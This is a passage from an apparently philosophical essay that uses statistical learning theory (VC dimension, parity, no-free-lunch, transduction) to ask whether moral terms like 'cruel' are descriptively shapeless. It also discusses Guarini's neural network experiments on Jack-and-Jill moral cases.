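Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by asking how many cases a class of rules can label in every possible way. A class of rules shatters a set of cases if, for every way of assigning verdicts to those cases, some rule in the class produces exactly those verdicts. For example, there are eight ways to mark three points on a sheet of paper "wrong" or "not wrong". If the points don't all lie on one line, then for each marking we can draw a straight line with the wrong points on one side and the rest on the other. For any four points, there is at least one marking for which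 no such line exists. The truth-telling table is an example, since no line separates its two wrong acts from the others.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. It is 3 for straight lines on a sheet of paper and 21 for a linear unit with 20 features. For ten conjunctions joined by "or" it is at most 316, because shattering 317 cases would take 2^317 different rules and the class has fewer than that. For the class of all assignments it is 1,048,576.

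If a learner's rules shatter its training cases, fitting those cases is no achievement, because one of the rules would have fit them whatever the verdicts had been. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, describes VC dimension as a measure of "wiggle room". It differs from the number of adjustable quantities in a rule. Curves of the form y = a sin bx have only two such quantities, but a curve with narrow enough waves can pass close to almost any set of points, and the VC dimension of these curves is infinite.

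Kelly and Mayo-Wilson explain that if the VC dimension is finite, we can calculate in advance a sample size that makes the learner's rule nearly as good as the best in its class, with whatever probability we choose. If it's infinite, no such sample size exists. UW-Madison also gives a lower limit: with fewer than (V − 1)/(32e) examples, where V is the VC dimension and e is the tolerated error, a learner risks exceeding that error for some category in the class and some source of cases. For the class of all assignments, this limit is about 328,000 examples, so the patternless case is difficult even if the formula for a sufficient sample size overestimates the number needed.

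Learning is still possible when the VC dimension is infinite. Given enough examples, some methods get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule for any source of cases, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples will be enough. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call such methods universally consistent, and they include certain nearest-neighbour methods. Strevens imagines a science built around such a method, with no laws, only an enormous and ever-growing data bank. A community's moral verdicts could in principle go into a similar data bank. It is therefore more informative to ask how fast a learner improves than whether it would eventually match the insiders on a fixed set of features.

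### Parity: enough information, no way to use it

Even with the gerrymandered categories, a learner can have enough examples to determine the right rule and still be unable to find it. Finding a set of three conjunctions that fits the training cases is, in the worst case, as hard as colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. According to UW-Madison, a learner that considers a larger class of rules can sometimes find a fitting one more easily, though it needs more examples.

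The most studied example is parity. A moral code based on parity would count an act as wrong when it has an odd number of the 20 features. Adding or removing any feature flips the verdict, whatever the other features are, so parity is the extreme case of context reversal. The truth-telling table is parity with two features.

Suppose a learner knows only that the verdict depends on the parity of some of the 20 features. There are 2^20 possibilities, so the formula gives about 170 examples, fewer than for a conjunction. The computation is also easy. Each example gives an equation about which features matter, in arithmetic that tracks only odd and even, and the learner can solve these equations by elimination, as in school algebra. A few more than 20 random examples are usually enough.

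Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which reduces their error in small steps. If all 20 features matter, a network that computes the parity of 19 of them will be right whenever the twentieth is absent and wrong whenever it's present. It will be right half the time, the same as guessing, so its error doesn't indicate that it is close to the rule.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result to Michael Kearns, who proved that no learner given only averages over many cases can efficiently learn the class of parities. Ordinary gradient descent over a whole data set is such a learner. "Efficiently" means the work stays manageable as features are added. With 20 features a computer could try all of the roughly one million possibilities, but with 200 it couldn't.

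The picture is more detailed now than "networks can't learn parity", and it depends on how many features matter:

- **A few features out of many.** Gradient descent can learn these. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, whose results appeared in 2022, includes both a proof for some networks and successful training runs for others. As *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) summarises the finding, the network makes gradual progress that doesn't show in its accuracy, and then the accuracy suddenly jumps.
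- **Many features, with many others irrelevant.** Here there are proofs of failure for gradient descent that averages over large batches of cases with limited numerical precision.
- **All the features.** Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that the outcome depends on the starting weights. A two-layer network whose weights all start at +1 or −1 can learn the rule perfectly in a reasonable number of steps. If the weights start at random values from a bell curve, the same network does no better than guessing.

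Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar trouble. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity, and constructed a four-layer one of realistic design that can. But *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers struggled to learn parity even though weights that compute it exist. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that fine-tuned transformers can learn rules that depend on only a few features, including parity over those features.

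Furman and colleagues found that a simplified relative of neural networks, with a condition on the size of its weights, does not get stuck at weights that no small change can improve, even for parity. Training can still be very slow, because the error is nearly flat around half-learned solutions and becomes flatter as the number of features grows.

Parity has a descriptive shape, since "an odd number of these features" is short and contains no moral words. So a category that a network fails to learn may still have a shape, and a different method might find it from the same examples.

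Kozachinskiy and colleagues use a measure called average sensitivity, which is the number of features that would each change the verdict if flipped alone, averaged over all cases. For parity with 20 features, it is 20. For the truth-telling example with 50 irrelevant facts added, it is 2, out of 52 features. Moral verdicts seem far closer to the truth-telling example than to parity, because most facts about an act, such as the weather, make no difference to whether it was wrong. Even the examples that defenders of shapelessness give usually depend on two or three facts. This suggests that the few-features result is the relevant one, though nobody can measure the sensitivity of moral verdicts without first settling on a list of features.

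### No free lunch, and grue

Every calculation so far began with a chosen class of rules. A learner with no preferences among rules couldn't generalize beyond its examples, and the no-free-lunch theorems make this precise.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates them with weather. An algorithm has to predict whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, using the days before. Of the eight possible sequences, any algorithm will predict one with no errors, three with one error, three with two errors and one with three errors. If all eight are equally likely, every algorithm gets half its predictions wrong on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what experience suggests.

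Averaged over all 2^1,048,576 ways of assigning verdicts to our descriptions, every learner is likewise right about half of the cases it hasn't seen. But patternless assignments dominate this average. The total number of assignments has 315,653 digits, and the number that ten conjunctions can produce has at most 96, so nearly all assignments are patternless. The theorem gives no reason to think that a community's moral verdicts are a random pick from all possible assignments. It does establish that a learner succeeds only if its inductive bias suits the category.

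How simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it, so a preference for simple rules may not be enough to give a learner the right bias. Nelson Goodman found this difficulty in the middle of the twentieth century. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the emeralds we'll dig up after the date. Grue looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need to mention the date to define "green".

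The truth-telling example has the same structure. When we described each act by F (falsity) and H (a hunter listening), the verdict needed their product as well. Suppose instead that we describe acts by H and a new feature G, which is 1 when exactly one of F and H is 1. The whole rule is then that an act is wrong when G is 1. Someone who started with G and H would instead find *falsity* awkward, since a statement is false when exactly one of G and H is 1. A learner that tries single-feature rules first will learn the category almost immediately if acts are described by G and H, but will be misled if they are described by F and H.

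The number of examples a category needs depends on the learner as well as the category. McDowell could make his point by saying that people who understand "cruel" have a vocabulary in which cruelty is a single feature, while outsiders have to build it out of other features, if they can. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson report that Harman and Kulkarni connect Goodman's problem with learning theory in two ways. The learner might exclude grue-like rules, or it might allow them but rank them below the rest.

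### Why large networks don't just memorise

Neural networks appear to do the second of these. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a standard collection of 50,000 pictures after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks learned the random labels, but they did no better than chance on new pictures because the labels had no pattern that could carry over to them. The same kinds of network did well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels.

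These networks are therefore so flexible that bounds based on VC dimension give no useful guarantee about their error on new examples. Many researchers concluded that the existing theory of generalization needed replacing.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees. He reproduces the pattern in Zhang's results with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, which can also fit noisy labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably well. He attributes this to what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that the method excludes no rule but favours the simpler ones among those that fit. One example is a polynomial with terms up to x^15 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, and uses higher powers only as far as more complicated data require. In his tests it did as well as or better than both a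 quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same size, on small and large samples.

In the example with 20 features, such open-mindedness requires few extra examples. The learner now considers lists of conjunctions of any length, which between them cover every possible assignment of verdicts. We give lists of length k a total weight of 1/2^k, shared equally among them. Wilson discusses bounds in which a rule's weight takes the place of the number of rules. If we change our formula in the same way, ln|H| becomes the logarithm of 1 divided by the weight of the rule the learner picks. For a list of ten conjunctions, this raises the requirement from 2,228 examples to 2,297, and the learner no longer has to assume that ten conjunctions are enough. If the verdicts came from coin tosses, any list that fitted them would be enormously long and have almost no weight, so the formula would give no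 useful guarantee.

It is less settled why the networks prefer simple rules. Many researchers credit gradient descent. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points to studies in which untrained networks, with random weights, already show the preference, which suggests that it comes from how the networks are built. *Deep lifts* (2026) supports this view, saying that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

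None of this guarantees that a preference for simple rules suits any particular subject. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* also identifies tasks on which the usual networks do worse because of their bias toward simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of these explanations, separates the claim that networks favour simple rules from the claim that they are right to do so, and an explanation of their success needs both. For photographs, much practical success supports the second claim. For moral verdicts we'd have to test it, because an argument from simplicity alone would assume that the category is simple in the features the network starts with, which is the point in dispute in the debate about shapelessness.

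### Stenseke on whether morality is learnable

Stenseke, a philosopher who studies the computational demands of ethical theories, applies this body of theory to virtue ethics, which stresses character and practical wisdom gained through experience. He asks how many labelled examples of courage a learner would need to see before it could classify new acts as courageous.

He answers that if "learnable" means learnable no matter where the cases come from or what the category is, the no-free-lunch theorems rule it out. He thinks it would be unfair to hold this against moral learners in particular, since it applies to learning anything. If we limit the class of rules, the bounds above apply and the number of examples is manageable. But a good rule in the class may still be hard to find, and for many classes the search is intractable in the worst case. He also admits that these worst-case results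 may matter little in practice, since large networks have often succeeded where theory didn't guarantee that they would.

Stenseke concludes that moral learning works only with an inductive bias, and that the real difficulty is justifying the moral assumptions built into that bias, not the computation. He quotes Karl Popper, who wrote that the architects of an induction machine must decide in advance what counts as similar in its world. Stenseke suggests that building such a machine presupposes an answer to the questions we wanted it to settle.

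This worry is serious if we want a machine to determine what courage really requires, but less serious if the machine only predicts what insiders will call courageous. For prediction, the bias only has to suit the insiders' use of the word, whether or not it is morally justified, and we can check that by comparing the machine's predictions with verdicts left out of its training data. A preference for short rules or smooth boundaries contains no moral assumptions anyway. Popper's remark does apply to the features, however. If the designers describe acts only by the facts they already consider morally relevant, they have solved part of the similarity problem for the machine, and it is no longer much of an outsider.

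Stenseke also concludes from his whole survey that perfect moral machines are impossible, but McDowell's outsider needs to be only about as reliable as the insiders.

### What the four claims predict

We can now say what each of the four claims called "shapelessness" implies about accuracy on new cases as the number of examples grows.

The claim that no single property belongs to all and only the cruel acts implies almost nothing about how many examples a classifier needs to learn the category. A category like Tsu's family of games also has no single property that belongs to all and only its members, and a linear unit can learn it from a handful of examples.

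Without a short rule, learning should be slower, but it can still continue. The gerrymandered category needs about nine times as many examples as a single conjunction to reach 90% accuracy. For 99% accuracy, the formula gives about 22,300 examples, ten times the number needed for 90%. Accuracy should keep rising until it reaches the limit set by disagreement among insiders. A learner with an unsuitable bias, or one facing something like parity, might show no progress for a long time before its accuracy rises.

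If no pattern connects descriptions to verdicts, accuracy on new descriptions should never rise. It would stay at 50%, or at 70% if 70% of acts get the same verdict and the learner always guesses that one. The test has to leave out descriptions from the training set, because including them could make accuracy appear to rise. This is the easiest of the four claims to refute, since any lasting improvement over guessing on new descriptions counts against it.

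The shapelessness thesis, that no descriptive similarity unites everything in the category, makes a less definite prediction. On one version, loose generalisations help the learner only up to a point, because the features don't fully determine whether an act is tactful. Accuracy would rise well above chance and level off below the rate at which insiders agree with one another. A learner whose descriptions omit something relevant would produce the same curve, so we'd need to test whether accuracy levels off at a higher point with richer descriptions.

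Alternatively, the category might consist of endlessly many kinds of case with nothing in common, as the stories about kindness suggest. Suppose half of all cases are of the first kind, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third, and so on. The learner can recognise each kind from its description, but a coin toss set each kind's verdict, so knowing the verdicts on some kinds doesn't help it predict the others. The VC dimension is infinite, and no description shorter than the endless list covers the category. Yet after 1,000 examples, only about one new case in 700 will be of a kind the learner hasn't seen, and it will guess half of those correctly, so its overall accuracy will be about 99.9%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds will be 50%, and more examples will make those kinds rarer without improving its accuracy on them.

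## What a successful classifier would show about shapelessness

Suppose a classifier receives only descriptions of acts, with no moral words in them, and agrees with competent judges about new acts as often as the judges agree with one another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would take this result as support for their argument that people who can apply "wrong" to new acts after a limited number of examples must have picked up something that wrong acts have in common, however complex. On Tsu's account of their argument, nothing else would explain this competence as well.

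This argument leaves a gap when it is applied to people, because they bring more to a new case than the examples they learned from. They share needs, feelings and a sense of what matters, and these might guide them from old cases to new ones even if the acts had nothing descriptive in common. The judges' concerns reach a classifier only through the training labels, and it receives only a description of each new act. If it still does much better than chance, the descriptions must contain information about the verdicts. So a classifier's success would be better evidence of a pattern than human competence is, at least for the kinds of act in the test.

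Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to what they consider a platitude, that predicates apply because of how things are. People who defend abortion but oppose infanticide have to explain the difference, as do people who call contraception unnatural but don't object to spectacles. These challenges make sense only if a descriptive likeness between two things is some reason to judge them alike. The three philosophers think it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" so consistently if right acts were just a mess at the descriptive level. Tsu replies that messiness comes in degrees, so acts with no property common to them all may still be fairly orderly. The number of examples a classifier needs before it does well on new cases is a rough measure of how messy they are.

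### Garfield on learnable patterns

Garfield claims that a learnable pattern has to be short and clear, which challenges this argument from competence. Tsu takes the claim from *Particularity and Principle* (2000). Back-propagation is one example of how a learner could learn a pattern that nobody can state, but it doesn't settle how complex the pattern can be.

Learning theory supports part of what Garfield claims, since a learner with limited experience can't pick up a pattern of unlimited complexity. But such a learner can still pick up rules far too complex for a person to state. Suppose someone hears verdicts on 10,000 acts while growing up, and 20 yes-or-no features describe each act. By the formula for a sufficient number of examples, with the same tolerances as before, those verdicts are enough to learn any rule made of up to 45 conjunctions joined by "or". Such a rule can contain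 900 conditions, and a philosopher who tried to define the category would almost certainly fail.

Handwriting is a real example. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe the problem of deciding whether a scrawl is meant as the letter Q. The classifier receives only a long list of numbers for the shades of grey in a scanned square. Nobody can say which lists of numbers make a Q, but programs learned long ago to read handwritten zip codes.

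Garfield's challenge still has some force, for two reasons. First, the formula gives the number of examples that are enough to identify a rule, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of finding one that fits them, which can be great. Second, a pattern's length depends on the learner's vocabulary. If children turned out to apply "cruel" correctly after a few dozen examples, the formula would imply that they had either learned a very simple rule or started with a strong bias toward the right one. A defender of shapelessness could then say that this bias consists in sharing other people's concerns, which is close to what McDowell thought.

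### A shape in the acts or a model of the judges

Tsu develops this idea into a reply to the argument from competence. Perhaps the acts we call wrong have no shape of their own and are united by our responding to them all in the same way. On this view, competence with a moral word means sharing what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including a sense of what is funny or outrageous and of what resembles what. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they had in common, yet still not understand why they were pious.

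The example is about understanding, but the argument it answers is about prediction. A foreigner who has noticed what the dances have in common can predict that people will call the next one pious. He will struggle with a different sort of act, such as giving up a career to live near one's father, because nothing in the dances prepares him for it. A classifier might have the same difficulty, depending on what other examples it has and how they are related, and we can find out whether it does only by testing it.

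Tsu also points out that McDowell can accept that the acts have a shape. McDowell claims only that they needn't have one, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that they must. Finding a shape for one moral word therefore wouldn't refute McDowell's claim, although it would make the claim less interesting.

A network that predicts the judges' responses very well could be both a model of the judges and a way of sorting the acts themselves. Poisons are similar. Arsenic, cyanide and snake venom have little in common chemically, and we group them by their effect on the body. Researchers nevertheless train classifiers to predict toxicity from the structure of molecules. If a classifier did this perfectly, its weights would amount to a crude model of human physiology, since physiology determines which molecules do harm, and the same weights would sort molecules by their structure.

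The moral case has the same form. Here x is the description of an act, J(x) is the verdict the judges would give, and N(x) is the network's output. If N(x) = J(x) for nearly every act in the test, then N is a model of the judges, because J describes how they would judge. N is also a classification of acts, because its only input is the description of an act. If the judges' verdicts depend only on x, the acts they would call wrong are exactly those that meet some condition on x. An outsider who wanted to mimic the judges wouldn't care whether we said she had a theory of acts or a theory of judges.

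The classifier's labels don't even need to refer to anything observable. In Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's example, a scrawl counts as a Q if the writer intended to write one, and that intention can't be observed the way the shades of grey in an image can. *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (Harman and Kulkarni 2009) makes the general point that labels can stand for relatively unobservable things, such as psychological states, with the people in those states supplying the labels. The method works for handwriting because writers' intentions affect their marks in regular ways.

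Whether a network has learned something about the acts or about the judges matters if the judges change. Suppose a community that saw nothing wrong with caning schoolchildren comes to regard it as cruel. The acts are the same, but the classifications of a network trained on the old verdicts will no longer match the community's. Someone who believes caning was always cruel will say the network learned the old judges' mistake, while someone who thinks cruelty is whatever the community responds to in a certain way will say its classifications were correct at the time.

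Väyrynen notes that a response-based view of moral words implies shapelessness only if we can't characterise the responses, and the conditions under which they count, in purely non-evaluative terms. Suppose cruel acts are those that cause a certain kind of revulsion in most observers who know the facts. Psychologists could describe that revulsion without evaluating anything, so cruelty would have a descriptive shape, though we would have to refer to observers to describe it, as we have to refer to bodies to describe poison. McDowell's own view is nearer to the claim that cruel acts are those that *merit* revulsion. "Merit" is an evaluative word, and we couldn't learn when people ought to feel revulsion even from a network that predicts it perfectly. Väyrynen adds that such views are more controversial than the shapelessness thesis itself, so they give it little independent support.

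### The cases in the test and all the others

The thesis is about a term's extension, which includes every possible case, but a test can include only some of them. If a classifier agrees with the judges about all of 1,000 randomly chosen new cases, we can be 95% confident that it would disagree with them about fewer than 0.3% of further cases from the same source. But in the truth-telling example, where one hearer in a thousand is a hunter, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 cases involves a hunter, in which case a classifier that calls a statement wrong whenever it's false would get a perfect score.

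The source of cases can also change. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, recalls that in 1703 Jacob Bernoulli explained to Leibniz how past examples could reveal the odds that a young person would outlive an old one. Leibniz objected that new diseases appear, so no number of past deaths can set limits on the future. New kinds of moral case appear too, such as removing organs from a patient on a ventilator, which nobody could have had a view about before ventilators existed.

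Shafer adds that a classifier can do well even when the mix of cases changes, as long as the relation between features and labels stays fairly stable. Supervenience guarantees a stable relation if the descriptions are complete and the labels are correct. But real descriptions are partial, so an omitted fact that never mattered in the old cases may matter in the new ones. Even if the relation is stable, a classifier can't learn it in a region where it has had too few examples.

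A classifier with a good record also may not have discovered the true rule. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that the methods Harman and Kulkarni discuss are designed to predict accurately, and that this can lead us to choose a rule we know is false. Suppose we know that a curve contains a term in x^5 but have only a few noisy measurements of it. A curve without that term will often predict new points better, because the measurements aren't enough to estimate so many coefficients accurately. Likewise, when a classifier learns from 2,000 examples, the boundary that best predicts verdicts may be simpler than the real one.

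Within these limits, success would refute a premise of the outsider argument, that no outsider could mimic the insiders, over the range of cases the test represents. Defenders of shapelessness could still appeal to cases outside that range, but the thesis would lose most of its appeal, because they argue for it with ordinary cases such as kicked dogs, forgotten party guests and children who want chocolate. If a classifier could handle stories like these and endless variations on them, the outrunning that the thesis is supposed to explain wouldn't occur in such cases.

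Success would not directly refute the claim about real similarity. Even perfect accuracy in every possible case would show only that some descriptive condition matches the moral term exactly, which supervenience already implies. If a finite learner found that condition from a limited sample, its success would also rule out a patternless list and suggest that the acts resemble one another in whatever respects the classifier uses.

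A defender can deny that this is a *real* similarity, because nobody could recognise it as a resemblance without already having the moral concept. She then has to say what a real similarity does that a learnable boundary doesn't. The most promising answer is that a real similarity lets us understand why the acts belong together. Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, argues that induction in general aims at understanding as well as reliability. Someone who has met many drunks can classify a staggering stranger as drunk by comparing him with them, but to explain why he is staggering, she needs the generalisation that alcohol impairs muscle control. A classifier could similarly pick out the cruel acts without giving anyone a reason why they are cruel. McDowell's suggestion that we may need the word "cruel" to understand what unites them would then survive.

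Harman and Kulkarni accept that learning theory isn't a complete theory of induction. They suggest that the inductive bias could reflect the wish for understanding if the learner preferred rules that explain more. For moral terms, this would mean looking for classifiers whose boundaries people can interpret. If the best interpretable classifier did about as well as the best uninterpretable one, the defender's answer would be much less appealing.

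Everything above assumes that the classifier works from descriptions alone, which is hard to arrange. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) presents COMETH, a system that predicts people's moral evaluations from short phrases about the context of an act. A language model produces the phrases from groups of similar scenarios, and it is instructed to avoid moral terms and choose features that distinguish the groups. Even if the phrases contain no moral words, the model that chose them learned from human writing, which is full of moral judgment. Choosing to mention that a patient consented, and not the colour of the curtains, is already part of what McDowell thought only an insider could do. A strict test would require a list of features chosen without regard to their moral relevance.

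### What failure would show

If the classifier fails, researchers can to some extent separate shapelessness from the other possible causes, which are too few examples, a poor method and missing features. They can give a new group of insiders only the descriptions the classifier received. If the insiders reproduce the original verdicts and the classifier can't, the descriptions contain enough information for someone with the moral concept to judge the cases. If the insiders also do badly, the descriptions are at fault, and the classifier's failure is not evidence for or against shapelessness. To check the method, researchers can try several very different learners on the same examples, since some kinds of learner fail on rules, such as parity, that others learn easily.

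Mixed standards can also make a category look worse than it is. Väyrynen discusses "a good philosopher", which people apply on the basis of several qualities, such as clarity, originality and rigour, and to which they give different weights in different settings. Suppose one hiring committee scores candidates by twice their clarity plus their rigour, another by their clarity plus twice their rigour, and both accept scores above 6. A candidate with 3 for clarity and 1 for rigour gets 7 from the first committee and 5 from the other. If researchers pool the decisions without recording who made them, they will find identical candidates with opposite labels. Once the committee is included in the description, a simple weighted sum reproduces every decision. ("Clarity" and "rigour" may themselves be evaluative, so these scores wouldn't suit an outsider, but the same thing can happen with any features.)

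If a classifier still did much worse than the insiders after all these checks, that would make shapelessness more likely but would not prove it. Suppose someone thinks the classifier would be certain to fail if "cruel" were shapeless, and would have a 50% chance of failing if it were not. The failure should then double her odds that "cruel" is shapeless, but no more than that, because there might be a pattern that no known method can find.

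Failure of this kind would also weaken the argument from competence, because people would be correctly judging new cases from descriptions on which every classifier did poorly. The McDowellian explanation, that people do this by sharing responses, would then look more plausible than the explanation that they have learned to recognize something in the descriptions. But people might still just have a better inductive bias than the classifiers.

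A middling result seems more likely than either extreme. It would leave the shapelessness thesis open, since loose generalisations could account for it.

### Väyrynen's dilemma

Even a clear failure might show nothing special about morality. People have used shapelessness to argue against the two-part picture of moral judgment and against the view that moral properties are natural properties we could also describe in non-moral terms. Väyrynen argues that they face a dilemma over whether shapelessness is peculiar to evaluative words. If it isn't, we should expect equally large conclusions about other subjects, and these don't seem to follow. For example, "pain" and "belief" may pick out nothing that brain states have in common. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can accept this, since very different physical things can do the same job.

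If shapelessness is supposed to be peculiar to evaluative words, its defenders need evidence that is peculiar to those words. They rely on outrunning, which occurs when we can't specify what a word applies to without using that word or its equivalent. But Väyrynen finds outrunning in many non-evaluative words too. It's hard to say which things are painful without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" isn't an evaluative word. Philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. In biology, a bodily structure can keep its role in development when a gene beneath it is missing, because other genes take over. A biologist may therefore be unable to replace the structure's name with a description of the genes.

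McDowell might accept the comparison. He thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the rule, so he could say that his conclusions hold very widely. Väyrynen replies that this would commit him to a sweeping and highly controversial view, and that most other defenders of shapelessness show no sympathy for it.

The word "horse" also shows how little we can infer from the lack of a definition. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of 50,000 pictures in ten categories, one of which is horses. A network trained on it receives only the colour values of pixels, none of which is about horses as such, but it learns to recognise horses in new pictures. The pictures don't cover every possible horse, so the limits on sampled cases apply here as well. If descriptions fail to capture "cruel" only in the way they fail to capture "horse", we should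 expect a good classifier to learn it.

Researchers who want to test whether morality is special therefore need non-moral categories for comparison, and pictures of horses aren't a fair match for stories about people. A better test would have the same insiders label whether the act in each story was cruel, whether it was painful and whether it was funny. Suppose the insiders agree with one another 95% of the time on each word, and the classifier reaches 85% on each. Then the difficulty comes from human affairs in general, or from the descriptions. If the classifier reaches 94% on "painful" and "funny" but only 85% on "cruel", the lower score on "cruel" needs its own explanation.

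The third word, "funny", is included to test a suggestion by Dancy. He thinks the concepts that outsiders can't follow are those whose point depends on some human interest, and Väyrynen takes "funny" to be an example. If the classifier did well on "painful" but badly on both "funny" and "cruel", that would support Dancy's suggestion over the idea that evaluative words are a special case.

### Harman on transduction

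In 2005 Gilbert Harman used learning theory to defend a weak form of particularism. He argued that someone can be justified in accepting a specific moral judgment without first accepting, even tacitly, an exceptionless general principle, because a learner can sometimes do better by judging new cases directly than by inferring a general rule and applying it. Vapnik called such direct inference transduction. Harman saw no reason why the result shouldn't carry over to moral judgments, though he thought it a difficult empirical question whether people reason this way about morality or anything else.

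Transduction can do better because it is an easier task. With 20 yes-or-no features, a complete rule has to give a verdict on each of 1,048,576 possible descriptions. If only five new cases need verdicts, the learner has to choose among at most 32 ways to assign them. The learner can also use the new cases' features, though not their labels, to help decide where the boundary should go.

Suppose a learner hears that arriving at a meeting on time isn't rude and arriving 20 minutes late is. An inductive learner might put the boundary halfway, at 10 minutes, and apply this rule to everyone. A transductive learner waits to see who has to be judged. One method Vapnik proposed puts the boundary in the widest gap between cases, including the new ones. If three people arrive 4, 8 and 12 minutes late, the widest gap is between 12 and 20 minutes, so the learner judges that none of them was rude. If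 two people arrive 12 and 16 minutes late on another day, the widest gap is between 0 and 12 minutes, so the learner judges that both were rude.

The person who came 12 minutes late gets different verdicts on the two days, and no single rule about minutes could produce both. In this sense, the learner resembles a particularist. It also looks inconsistent, but Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, suggest that transduction might explain some experimental results that other people took to show human irrationality. They say only that transduction provides a possible account of one sort of particularism.

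In his comments on their book, Thagard replied that inference from cases to cases is an old idea. John Stuart Mill described reasoning by analogy in this way, and Bertrand Russell thought it better to argue straight from the deaths of particular people to the mortality of Socrates than to go through "all men are mortal". Thagard found the same idea in psychologists' theories that people store individual examples of a concept, and in the standard interpretation of neural networks. He thought the new part was the use of information about which cases have come up. He knew of no psychological theory of concept learning that includes the use of such information, and no experiment showing that people can use it.

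Harman and Kulkarni doubted that Thagard's examples do without rules. A network with fixed weights gives a definite answer for every possible set of features, so it defines a rule, even if nobody can state it. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed store of examples does the same. This is awkward for anyone who wants to model moral judgment without principles using such systems, as Dancy did with prototypes. The rule covers every case in advance, though it may be nothing like a moral principle that a person could consult.

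But people don't have fixed weights or a fixed store of examples. Shafer describes on-line prediction, in which the learner finds out the right answer after each case and updates its rule before the next. He asks whether a rule that we use only once is a rule at all. Harman and Kulkarni answered that this isn't what they mean by transduction, because a transductive learner never finds out the right answers about the new cases. Shafer's question still seems worth asking about moral judgment, because someone who revises her view of rudeness slightly after every meeting has a rule at each moment but may never apply the same one twice.

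Rudeness could still have a descriptive shape, because Harman's argument is about how a person can be justified in a judgment, and his particularist could accept that all rude acts share a descriptive similarity. The transductive learner in the example relies on descriptive similarity throughout, since it groups people by how many minutes late they were. If lateness had no connection with rudeness, there would be no reason to put the boundary at the widest gap.

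## Experiments with hand-coded features of moral cases

Several researchers have described moral cases with a fixed list of features and trained classifiers on verdicts about them, which puts the classifiers in something like the outsider's position. Guarini did this to test Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might learn right from wrong without moral rules.

His cases all involve two people called Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the description comes from a list of six motives, such as self-defence and revenge, and eight consequences, such as saving the lives of many innocent people. Each phrase has its own numerical code, and the network receives a case one phrase at a time. Between phrases, it copies the outputs of its 24 hidden units to another 24 units, which serve as a short-term memory of the case so far. After the last phrase,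 the output should be 1 if the act was permissible and −1 if it wasn't.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He gives no overall accuracy, but he does report results for cases modelled on an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who needs your kidneys to filter his blood and will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The training set had four cases of each kind, and the test set had 33 of each. The network classified all 66 test cases in line with those labels.

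There are only eight examples, but the distinction is easy. Suppose killing counts −2, letting die counts 0 and escaping the burden counts +1. Killing to escape the burden then totals −1, and letting die to escape it totals +1. No feature's weight has to change sign from case to case, so even a linear unit could tell these cases apart.

Guarini also examined how the hidden units represented all 326 cases. Each case produces 24 outputs, so it corresponds to a point in 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points varied most. The direction of greatest variation had permissible cases at one end and impermissible ones at the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

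In the hidden layer, one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. (Guarini measured distance relative to each group's spread, so a point equally far from both groups' centres counts as nearer to the more scattered group.) He suggests that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer and that the output layer reverses the balance. On this account, killing counts against the act at both layers, but by different amounts. Two further tests fit his explanation. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" on its own as impermissible. When he kept the escape from the burden but replaced "kills" with a code the network had never seen, it classified the case as permissible.

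### Surveyable standards and Dancy's possible replies

Guarini thinks contributory standards describe the network's behaviour best. As a contributory standard, "killing is wrong" means that killing counts against an act, though other considerations may outweigh it. He prefers a weak version, in which a consideration always counts in the same direction but by varying amounts. For example, planning a killing might make it worse in a bank robbery but less bad in a just war, where planning keeps the killing within limits.

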